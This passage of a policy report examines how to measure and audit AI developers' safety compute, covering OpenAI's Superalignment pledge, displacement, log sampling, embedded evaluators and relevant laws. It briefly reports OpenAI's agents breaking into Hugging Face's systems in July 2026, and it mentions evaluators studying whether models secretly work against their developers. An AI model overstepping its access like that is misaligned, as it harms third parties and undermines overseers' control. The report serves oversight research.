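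To compare two companies, the assessor needs a method that divides the whole bill and treats both companies alike. The Shapley value is a reasonable choice, mainly because the result doesn't depend on how finely each company breaks down its bill. The assessor should also group the uses the same way at both companies, for example by treating all product testing as one use.

Suppose a second developer has the same research budget of 1,000, spends 72 on safety and shares none of it with products. Its safety share is 7.2% by every method. The first developer's share is slightly higher by the Shapley value (7.5%) but lower by incremental cost (6%). The assessor should conclude that the two are about equal, since the order depends on the method. Similarly, a 1968 study of six diversified companies, described by Biddle and Steinberg, found that changing how a company divided its common costs could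 change which divisions seemed to perform best.

The Shapley value also suits comparisons over time. Young shows that some other methods give odd results when costs change. In the TVA overrun example, a method that water agencies commonly use reduces power's share by $169,000 when the total cost rises by another $3 million. The Shapley value divides such an increase equally among the uses, so no use's share falls when the project becomes more expensive.

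Dividing costs by several methods also requires a cost estimate for every possible combination of uses, which means seven estimates for three uses and 1,023 for ten. Young describes 18 Swedish municipalities that shared a water supply and would have needed 262,143 estimates, so the analysts combined them into six groups. For most developers, two groups, safety and products, are probably enough, with a third only if it uses a large part of the shared resource.

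Direct tracing is still useful when the developer won't provide estimates, because the assessor can check the figure against records. An assessor who does get estimates should publish the Shapley figure with the incremental and stand-alone costs. The result in the example would be 7.5%, with a range of 6% to 9%. The developer should also disclose the three costs behind it (here 40, 60 and 70) so that anyone who prefers another method can redo the calculation.

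## Checking whether a pledged resource was delivered and added to the total

When a developer pledges resources to safety, an assessor should check whether they went to safety work and whether the company's total safety resources grew as a result. A developer can deliver everything it pledged without increasing the total if it takes the resources from existing safety work.

Before checking either, the assessor should write down four things:

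- the quantity pledged, and the work it is for
- the denominator, meaning the total that any percentage applies to, and its date
- the period, and whether the amount applies to each year or to the whole period
- the baseline, meaning what safety would have received without the pledge

It is best to decide what will count as delivering the pledged resource and adding it to the total on the day the pledge is announced, because once the results are known, both the developer and its critics will have a preferred interpretation.

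### OpenAI's pledge of July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It did not fully specify any of the four points.

| | What OpenAI announced | What it left open |
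|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 20%, for aligning superintelligence | How much would go to the new team, since OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute" |
| Denominator | Compute secured by July 2023 | How much that was, and whether it included chips on order |
| Period | Four years | Whether 20% applied to each year or to all four together |
| Baseline | Existing work on the safety of current models would continue alongside | How much compute OpenAI already used for alignment |

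The size of a pledge can depend on the period over which it is measured. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, which can stand in for the July 2023 figure. A fifth of that is 20,000. Running 20,000 chips for four years provides 80,000 chip-years, while using 5% of the 100,000 each year provides only 20,000. If OpenAI had planned to use 1% a year for the first three years, it would have had to deliver 3,000 chip-years by July 2026 and another 17,000 in the final year. Nobody could then be certain that it had broken the pledge until July 2027.

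### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

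Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, so the team was very likely short of compute. Their account is weaker evidence about the company as a whole, because other teams may have worked on the same problem and Superalignment existed for only ten months of the pledge's four years.

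That summer five US senators asked OpenAI to describe its steps towards the 20% if it was honouring the pledge, and to give the actual percentage if it wasn't (*Letter to OpenAI*, office of Senator Brian Schatz). This was an unfortunate way to ask, because OpenAI could say it was honouring the pledge without giving a figure.

OpenAI's Chief Strategy Officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a letter to US lawmakers that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also said it had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman then repeated the commitment on social media as "at least 20%", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

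OpenAI had a point about the team, since it said in 2023 that many teams would contribute to the alignment of superintelligence. But the 2024 version covers safety in general, which could include the tests and filters for current products that OpenAI had described as separate existing work. If a developer already used 15% of its compute for that work (an invented figure), it would need another 20% to keep the 2023 pledge, but only another 5% to keep the 2024 version.

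There appears to be no public accounting of how much compute OpenAI has delivered since. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, former employee Rosie Campbell testified that she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Her testimony was about teams, so it doesn't show how much compute safety work received. The judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but that outcome doesn't show how much compute safety work received either.

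OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring isn't evidence of delivery either, because it has a different denominator.

### How the pledge shrank as OpenAI grew

OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in 2023, so the promised amount stayed fixed while the company grew. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and says it grew 9.5-fold over the next two years. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of capacity into chips and assumes the most generous interpretation, that OpenAI owed 20,000 H100-equivalents at all times.

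| End of year | OpenAI's compute, H100-equivalents | 20% of that year's compute | The fixed 20,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 80,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 340,000 | 1.2% |

By the end of 2025, someone who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would have overestimated it by a factor of 17. The factor is lower, at 9.5, when measured in power, because newer chips do more work per watt. If OpenAI owed only 5% a year, the pledge had fallen to 0.3% of its compute. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would make the pledge's original 0.04 gigawatts less than 1% of the total.

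Pledging a fixed amount can be reasonable, since a company can't know how fast it will grow, and 20,000 H100-equivalents was a huge resource for alignment research in 2023. But the pledge gets easier to keep every year as the company's compute grows. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's safety research used about 4% of its compute in July 2026. The same share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have been 68,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the pledge. So if all of OpenAI's safety work counts, it could probably have kept the pledge by 2025 without any special effort.

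### Measuring displacement

To find out whether a pledge added to the total, the assessor has to estimate what would have happened without it. Displacement is the part of the earmarked resource that other safety work lost, or failed to gain:

displacement = 1 − (actual safety total − expected total without the pledge) / earmarked amount

At 0%, the whole amount was added to the total, and at 100%, none of it was. Above 100%, safety has less than it would probably have had without the pledge.

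Suppose a developer uses 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety and pledges another 4. A year later it uses 8 of 200 units for safety. Over the same year its research compute grew from 60 units to 80, and the rest of the growth went to serving customers. (All the figures are invented.)

| What safety would have received without the pledge | Expected total | Calculation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
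| The same amount as before | 5 | 1 − (8 − 5) / 4 | 25% |
| The same share of research compute | 6.7 | 1 − (8 − 6.7) / 4 | 67% |
| The same share of all compute | 10 | 1 − (8 − 10) / 4 | 150% |

The developer can truthfully say that safety compute rose by 60%, but a critic would also be right to point out that safety's share of all compute fell from 5% to 4%.

The flat baseline is hard to defend for a company that has doubled in size, since its safety teams would probably have grown somewhat anyway. A constant share of all compute may be too high a baseline, because a study of whether models deceive people doesn't need twice as many chips when a chatbot's number of users doubles. A constant share of research compute seems the best default for safety research. Filters and monitors on customers' traffic should have their own baseline, which grows with that traffic.

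The choice of baseline would matter a great deal for OpenAI. Suppose it had used 5% of its compute for safety in 2023 (also an invented figure), then delivered all 20,000 H100-equivalents and cut no existing safety compute. Displacement against a flat baseline would be zero, even though safety's share of OpenAI's total compute would have fallen to about 1.5% by the end of 2025.

The earmarked amount in the formula should be the amount the developer delivered. If the developer in the table had delivered only 2 of its 4 pledged units, and safety compute had risen from 5 to 7, both delivered units would have been added to the flat baseline. Dividing by 4 would give a displacement of 50%, as if the 2 missing units had been offset by cuts elsewhere, when no such cuts had happened.

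Small pledges are very hard to test. An error of 1 unit in the baseline changes the estimated displacement by 25 percentage points for a pledge of 4 units, but by 100 points for a pledge of 1 unit, which is the difference between the whole pledge being added to the total and none of it. A developer could also lower its baseline by cutting safety work shortly before announcing a pledge, so the assessor should use the average of several earlier quarters as the baseline.

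Compute does move this easily in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026, in the week after the company restricted the use of its Astra model for security reasons, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips, and they would presumably do the same with a safety team's unused chips.

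### Evidence from foreign aid

Economists have long studied this problem in foreign aid, where a government that receives money earmarked for schools may spend less of its own money on them. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) compared earmarked aid with government spending in each sector in a sample of developing countries. Governments that received cheap loans for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending in those sectors and used the money elsewhere. Only loans for transport and communications went fully to their intended purpose.

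*Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe 2013) later pointed out a flaw in comparisons of this kind. Donors deliver some aid outside the government's budget, for example by paying foreign advisers directly. That aid never appears in the government's accounts, so researchers may conclude that the government cut its own spending when it didn't. After separating on-budget from off-budget aid, Van de Sijpe found that technical cooperation, which is mostly off-budget, displaced little of governments' own spending on education and health.

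An assessor of an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the developer in the example keeps its 5 units of internal safety compute and delivers the 4 pledged units to outside researchers through a cloud company. If the assessor takes the safety total only from the developer's internal log, it stays at 5 and displacement seems to be 100%. Counting the outside compute raises the total to 9, and displacement against a flat baseline is zero. The pledge and the total must therefore follow the same rule on whether outside compute counts.

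Money labelled for a purpose is sometimes spent on that purpose even when nobody enforces the label. The UK's Winter Fuel Payment is cash that older people may spend however they like. Beatty and colleagues (2014), in *Cash by Any Other Name?*, estimated that households spent more than 40% of it on fuel, when they would have spent about 3% if they had treated it like other income. Van de Walle and Mu (2007), in *Fungibility and the Flypaper Effect of Project Aid*, studied a project to repair rural roads in Vietnam. Local governments repaired fewer kilometres than the project had paid for, but they built more new roads, so the money still went largely to roads.

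A safety label on compute may also have some effect, because managers may hesitate to divert a budget that everyone knows is for safety. I would not expect the effect to be as strong as with fuel payments, because managers get quarterly requests from product teams that want the money, and pensioners do not.

Displacement can take years to appear. *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon, 2004) found that US federal grants for schools with many poor pupils at first raised school spending by about their full amount, but within three years local governments had offset much of the increase by contributing less themselves. An assessor who finds no displacement after six months should keep repeating the test for at least a few years.

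### How California checks its utilities

California has a working system for comparing utilities' planned and actual safety spending. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides in advance how much utilities may collect from customers, but a utility has considerable freedom to move the money afterwards. On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Auditors working for the commission found that PG&E had for years spent less on its gas pipelines than customers had paid it to spend.

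In 2014 the commission ordered the large utilities to report every year on how their spending on safety programmes compared with the amounts it had authorised, and to explain large differences. A 2017 state law also requires utilities to notify the commission when they redirect money authorised for safety, reliability or maintenance.

The reasons for a gap between pledged and actual spending matter as much as its size. If a utility was authorised to spend $50 million on inspecting pipes and spent $35 million (invented figures), it may have found a cheaper method, fallen behind, or moved the money to more urgent repairs. The number of miles it inspected would help tell these apart. For an AI developer, the equivalent measures would be chip-hours used and tests completed.

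A developer's board could approve a plan for safety compute, staff and money before each year begins, and the company could later publish the planned and actual figures and explain any large gaps. The plan should cover all safety work, because a report on one pledged programme wouldn't show cuts to the others. Since compute can triple within a year, the plan should give safety's share of the total as well as the amount.

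No regulator authorises an AI developer's safety budget, so a developer could set a low target and beat it every year. Comparing pledged resources with those delivered would still reveal broken promises, but not whether the developer had promised enough.

### The pledges of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic's 2026 safety promises are mostly harder to test than the 2023 promise. In August OpenAI said it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no amount, denominator, period or baseline. In another 2026 statement, it promised to keep seeking technical solutions to alignment and to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". An assessor could check whether OpenAI had paused a training run, but only OpenAI decides when a pause is needed.

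OpenAI's coverage rules are more precise. They require monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one called Sol. An assessor with access to the compute log could look for jobs that ran without a monitor. OpenAI also said it would move safety and alignment work into its new secure research environments first, and the dates in the log would show whether it did. Neither promise sets a minimum for total safety resources.

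Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had already moved roughly 150 product engineers temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, in an effort that began in April. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 spent three months on this work, the total would be 37.5 full-time equivalents over a year, though reliability work is mostly not safety work. Anthropic also said it was "redoubling" its efforts on cybersecurity, but it gave no baseline figure.

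The largest pledge with a clear quantity is for a public benefit fund, not a safety budget. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it would commit 5% of its shares to the fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has not yet disclosed. The fund could support nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and efforts to soften AI's effect on jobs. An assessor could check whether the shares arrived, but would learn little from that about safety work inside the company. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation's pledged grants.

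In a little-noticed forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that developers use 25% of their compute for safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% is not a precise estimate of what AI needs, because it comes from a loose comparison with nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. Tying the commitment to a score is useful because a developer couldn't put it off by claiming that the danger was still far away. But the headline demand doesn't specify whether the 25% applies to research compute or to all compute.

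A testable pledge could be as short as a promise to use at least 10% of research compute for safety, by the narrow measure, in every quarter of 2027, compared with an average of 6% in 2026. An assessor could use the compute log to check whether the developer delivered, and the 6% baseline to measure what it added. Anthropic is closest to being able to make such a pledge, though it would first need to measure more than one week of compute use.

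## Having the figures verified

A developer writes the compute log that would show whether it kept a pledge, so an outside auditor has to check the log. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to establish both that the developer used the recorded compute as it claims and that it has no unrecorded compute. Staff and money need the same two checks.

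A developer can pass the first check because its log is labelled correctly, yet fail the second because the log is incomplete. Suppose the log covers 100,000 hours of chip time, 6,000 of them for safety, and every label is correct. If the developer also ran 25,000 hours of capability research that it didn't log, safety's true share is 4.8%, not 6%.

The auditor also needs a written standard for what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such standards, which are meant to limit gaming without discouraging responsible risk management. For example, a compute cap that counted safety tests would discourage developers from running them.

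### Checking the recorded work

The auditor starts from the log but can't rely on it, because the developer labels its own jobs. For a sample of projects, the auditor should read the code and the results, then interview the people who did the work. An interview might reveal, for example, that a test labelled as safety research mainly helped the product team choose between two versions of a model.

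In the disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose, 30 projects are chosen at random, in proportion to their compute. This is like picking a random hour of chip time and looking up which project used it, so a project with a tenth of the compute has a one-in-ten chance on each draw. If every project had the same chance, the sample could easily miss one huge mislabelled project among dozens of small ones.

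Suppose the auditor draws 30 safety projects this way and finds that all of them are correctly labelled. If a fraction *p* of the safety compute is really something else, each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of finding a correct label, and the probability that all 30 do is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05

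*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 9.5% of the safety compute is mislabelled. If the true fraction were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty. Larger samples give tighter limits.

| Projects checked, all correct | Upper limit on mislabelled safety compute |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
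| 300 | 1.0% |

A single mistake among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

If a developer reports 6% of its research compute as safety work and an auditor finds no errors in a sample of 30 of those projects, the true share is at least 5.4%, provided the total is right. That is precise enough for most purposes. The sample doesn't cover the other 94%, which could include unreported safety work, and checking that to within half a percentage point would require sampling about 560 projects. The auditor can usually skip this check, because a developer has little reason to hide safety work.

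The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every mislabelled project. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the limit rises from 9.5% to 11.9%. It also assumes that the developer can't predict which projects the auditor will draw.

Cryptography may eventually reduce the need to trust the log. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, proving a reply took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Proving every reply would take far too much GPU time, but proving one in 10,000 would add only about 0.7% to the total. The proof would show which model ran, but not whether it ran for a safety experiment.

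### Looking for resources outside the records

Even a perfect sample can't reveal unrecorded compute, because the auditor can only draw projects that are in the log. Evidence about it has to come from other sources, preferably people who don't work for the developer.

Purchase contracts are a good place for an auditor to start. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity, so suppliers such as Google and Amazon have their own records of what they delivered. The auditor should ask the suppliers directly for those records, as financial auditors ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. Suppose the contracts cover 50,000 chips for 30 days, or 36 million chip-hours, and the log accounts for 33 million, including idle time. The missing 3 million may be due to late deliveries or broken machines, but the developer should have to explain them.

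This comparison works only if the developer measures idle time directly, because an estimate made by subtraction would absorb any missing work.

Electricity use provides a rougher check. Suppose the jobs in the log should draw 80 megawatts and cooling should add 16, but the meter shows 108. About a ninth of the power is unexplained. Power use varies between jobs, so a small gap is only weak evidence that the log is incomplete. The check also can't detect data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

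The auditor can also compare power with spending. Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's chips nearly agreed, but its evidence for Anthropic was less consistent. An auditor who found a gap like Anthropic's would need to see the contracts before trusting either figure.

The financial statements offer another check, since an outside auditor has already examined the annual totals. If the log contains 2 billion chip-hours at an average price of $2, the developer should have spent about $4 billion on them. If the statements report compute costs of $5 billion, either the log is probably incomplete or the average price is probably wrong.

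Payroll records can confirm how many people the company employs. To check how they spent their time, the auditor could draw 30 working weeks at random from the time recorded as safety work and interview the staff involved. The arithmetic is the same as for projects. Interviews may also be the best way to find unrecorded compute, because a large cluster takes many people to run. Staff will be more candid if they can talk privately and the law protects them from retaliation.

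### How much error would remain

Relabelling, a favourable choice of period, or moving work outside the company can each make a figure misleading. Sampling addresses the first, and reports that cover every week of a quarter address the second. The third is the hardest to address and requires the contracts and accounts of affiliates and partners as well as the developer's own. Cloud providers could also help. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think it is probably possible to detect developers that split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation.

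Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a company under such a restriction would be under heavy pressure to get around it. They think auditing with additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the size of the figure being checked. If it means 6% of all compute, it would hardly affect a conclusion that a developer uses two-thirds of its compute to improve capabilities. But it is larger than the roughly 4% of all compute that Anthropic's safety research seems to use. An auditor of safety resources therefore needs tighter limits on the safety part of the log, though developers should have less reason to cheat as long as no law depends on the result.

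The volume of records makes verification difficult. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. An audit of compute would involve far more records, so it would probably depend on AI agents too, and people would have to check a sample of the agents' work.

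### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has gone further in keeping this promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

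Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some information. METR is at the third level, which has the broadest access and similar publication rights.

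OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
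- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of employee-level access, since the projects are short and OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluator's team. These limits would seriously weaken an audit of resources, because if the developer chooses which staff the auditor interviews, nobody is likely to mention a project that is missing from the log.

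None of the four OpenAI projects covers compute, staff or money. Zvi also points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This fits OpenAI's general description of evaluations, which it says usually test claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it compares with other models.

Anthropic has come closest to asking someone to check resource figures. In its September post on measuring AI development, it said outside evaluators would "monitor key metrics such as the ones in this piece", which include how the company allocates compute. According to Soni, Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, so an evaluator could check each new figure. But monitoring a metric could mean anything from reading a dashboard to rebuilding the figure from the log. Neither company has announced an audit of its safety share.

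Publishing the figures may also be difficult. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute information as an example of what the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could see the full log but publish only the safety share, the sample size and the number of errors. Competitors would learn little from these figures, but they might be able to work out the size of the next model from a total in chip-hours.

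### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

The consulting company Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. METR was to use its own funding, and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

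Money is only one source of dependence. In September, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR has disclosed that it gets access to AI products without paying for all the compute it uses, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence.

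Financial auditors have a similar problem, since the company they audit pays them. US law therefore bars them from selling many other services to the same client, and a public board inspects their work. AI evaluators have no such rules yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators can see or how they should report it.

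Control of publication caused the sharpest dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Reuters reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

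Under the terms it announced on 15 October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Redactions matter less for a safety share than for most findings about risk, because the result is a number that the auditor either confirms or doesn't. The audit contract should therefore guarantee that the auditor can publish that conclusion, however much of the supporting evidence the company redacts.

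An AI evaluator may not be the right auditor for all of this, though. METR's staff are well placed to judge whether an interpretability project counts as safety work, but an accounting firm has more experience tracing invoices and finding missing subsidiaries. A joint audit would cost more, but each organization would do the work it is suited to.

### What the laws and the accord require

Governments could require such audits, but so far they have mostly asked developers to describe how they manage risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that this kind of transparency is no longer enough. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, looks at the related area of AI systems that automate AI research and finds that no disclosure rule covers most of the important information.

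The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering resources. A company that signs its safety chapter promises that its management will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. These resources include staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum and doesn't require a published total, so a company can comply without revealing what share of its resources goes to safety. The duties apply to the model's provider, and the code has no method for adding up the resources of affiliates.

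Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information when it requests information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

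California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to report safety compute, staff or spending. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That test determines who has to comply but doesn't produce a group-wide resource figure.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, but a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer put its safety share in its framework, as Dean and Larsen recommend, this rule would probably cover the figure. But Anthropic spent more than $1 million on compute and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so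 embarrassment would probably deter the company more than the fine would.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's law, including its $500 million revenue threshold and its counting of affiliates. Neither law requires resource figures. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty, which also applies to false statements, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

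Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit, unlike the other state laws. In its July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and will probably compare a developer's conduct with its published safety framework. In that case, they would cover resource figures only if the framework contained some. The law's penalties and treatment of affiliates may differ from California's, so an assessor should check the statute for both.

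The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord does not cover resources, affiliates or how to conduct the reviews. President Trump has called it "morally binding", so a false claim of compliance carries no penalty under the accord, although consumer-protection law might still apply.

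ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. In December Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and would be a convenient place to require an audited safety share, since the companies will be hiring auditors anyway.

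Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. Fist and colleagues list three duties it would impose for models that developers use internally: describing how risk assessments affect the decision to use a model, sending confidential risk summaries to the Department of Commerce, and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. None of these would reveal how much a developer devotes to safety.

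### False statements to investors

Securities law can make a false figure much more expensive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement for a share offering contained a false statement of material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably investigated the statement, but the company can't.

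Suppose a prospectus overstates the safety share, investors buy $10 billion of stock, and the price falls by 3% when the overstatement is revealed. The investors could claim up to $300 million. The company could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

Statements outside a registration statement fall under Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule can apply even to a blog post if investors rely on the post. Under this rule, investors have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is difficult when the dispute is about how to classify dual-purpose work. Deliberate fraud can also lead to criminal charges and prison sentences for the people responsible.

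In either kind of civil claim, the false statement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A safety share of 5% instead of 6% might not qualify, since relabeling one percentage point of research compute doesn't change the company's profit. The case would be stronger if the company had told investors that its safety work was a reason to buy its shares.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to disclose less. US securities law generally doesn't punish silence unless the company had a duty to speak or the silence makes another statement misleading. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to keep a voluntary safety figure out of its filings and describe its safety work only in general terms. Moving compute disclosures into financial filings, as Dean and Larsen want, would work much better if a regulator first made the disclosures mandatory.

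## Combining the indicators into a judgement

Even when an audit confirms every figure, an assessor may still have to judge whether the developer takes safety seriously enough. Each figure leaves out something relevant, so the assessor needs several. The six below should be enough for most assessments, provided they all cover the whole company.

| Indicator | What it can detect | How it can mislead | How often to update it |
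|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and broad share of research compute | Low priority for safety | A short period may be unusual | Every quarter |
| Safety full-time equivalents and their turnover | Teams that shrink or lose experienced people | AI agents may now do some of the work | Every six months, and after a reorganisation |
| Estimated safety spending | Neglect of work that needs few chips, such as outside testing | It rises when chips get more expensive | Every year, with the audited accounts |
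| Compute per safety researcher | Researchers who can't get chips for their experiments | It rises when researchers leave | Every six months |
| Growth of safety relative to capability work | Safety falling behind although its total is rising | A pause in training makes it look good | Every year |
| Delivery on pledges | Broken promises and displacement | It favours developers that promise little | Every year, and at each deadline |

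Relative growth needs its own calculation:

relative growth = (safety compute now / a year ago) / (capability compute now / a year ago)

If safety compute grows from 60 units to 150 while capability compute grows from 850 to 2,550, relative growth is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. A result below 1 means safety compute is growing more slowly than capability compute, even though in this case it has more than doubled.

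The source of new safety compute also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main scenario, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers, mainly because slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn.

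### When the share and the amount disagree

Suppose Lab A has 100 units of research compute and gives 10% to safety, while Lab B has 500 units and gives 4%. Lab B gives a smaller share to safety but uses twice as much compute for it, 20 units compared with Lab A's 10.

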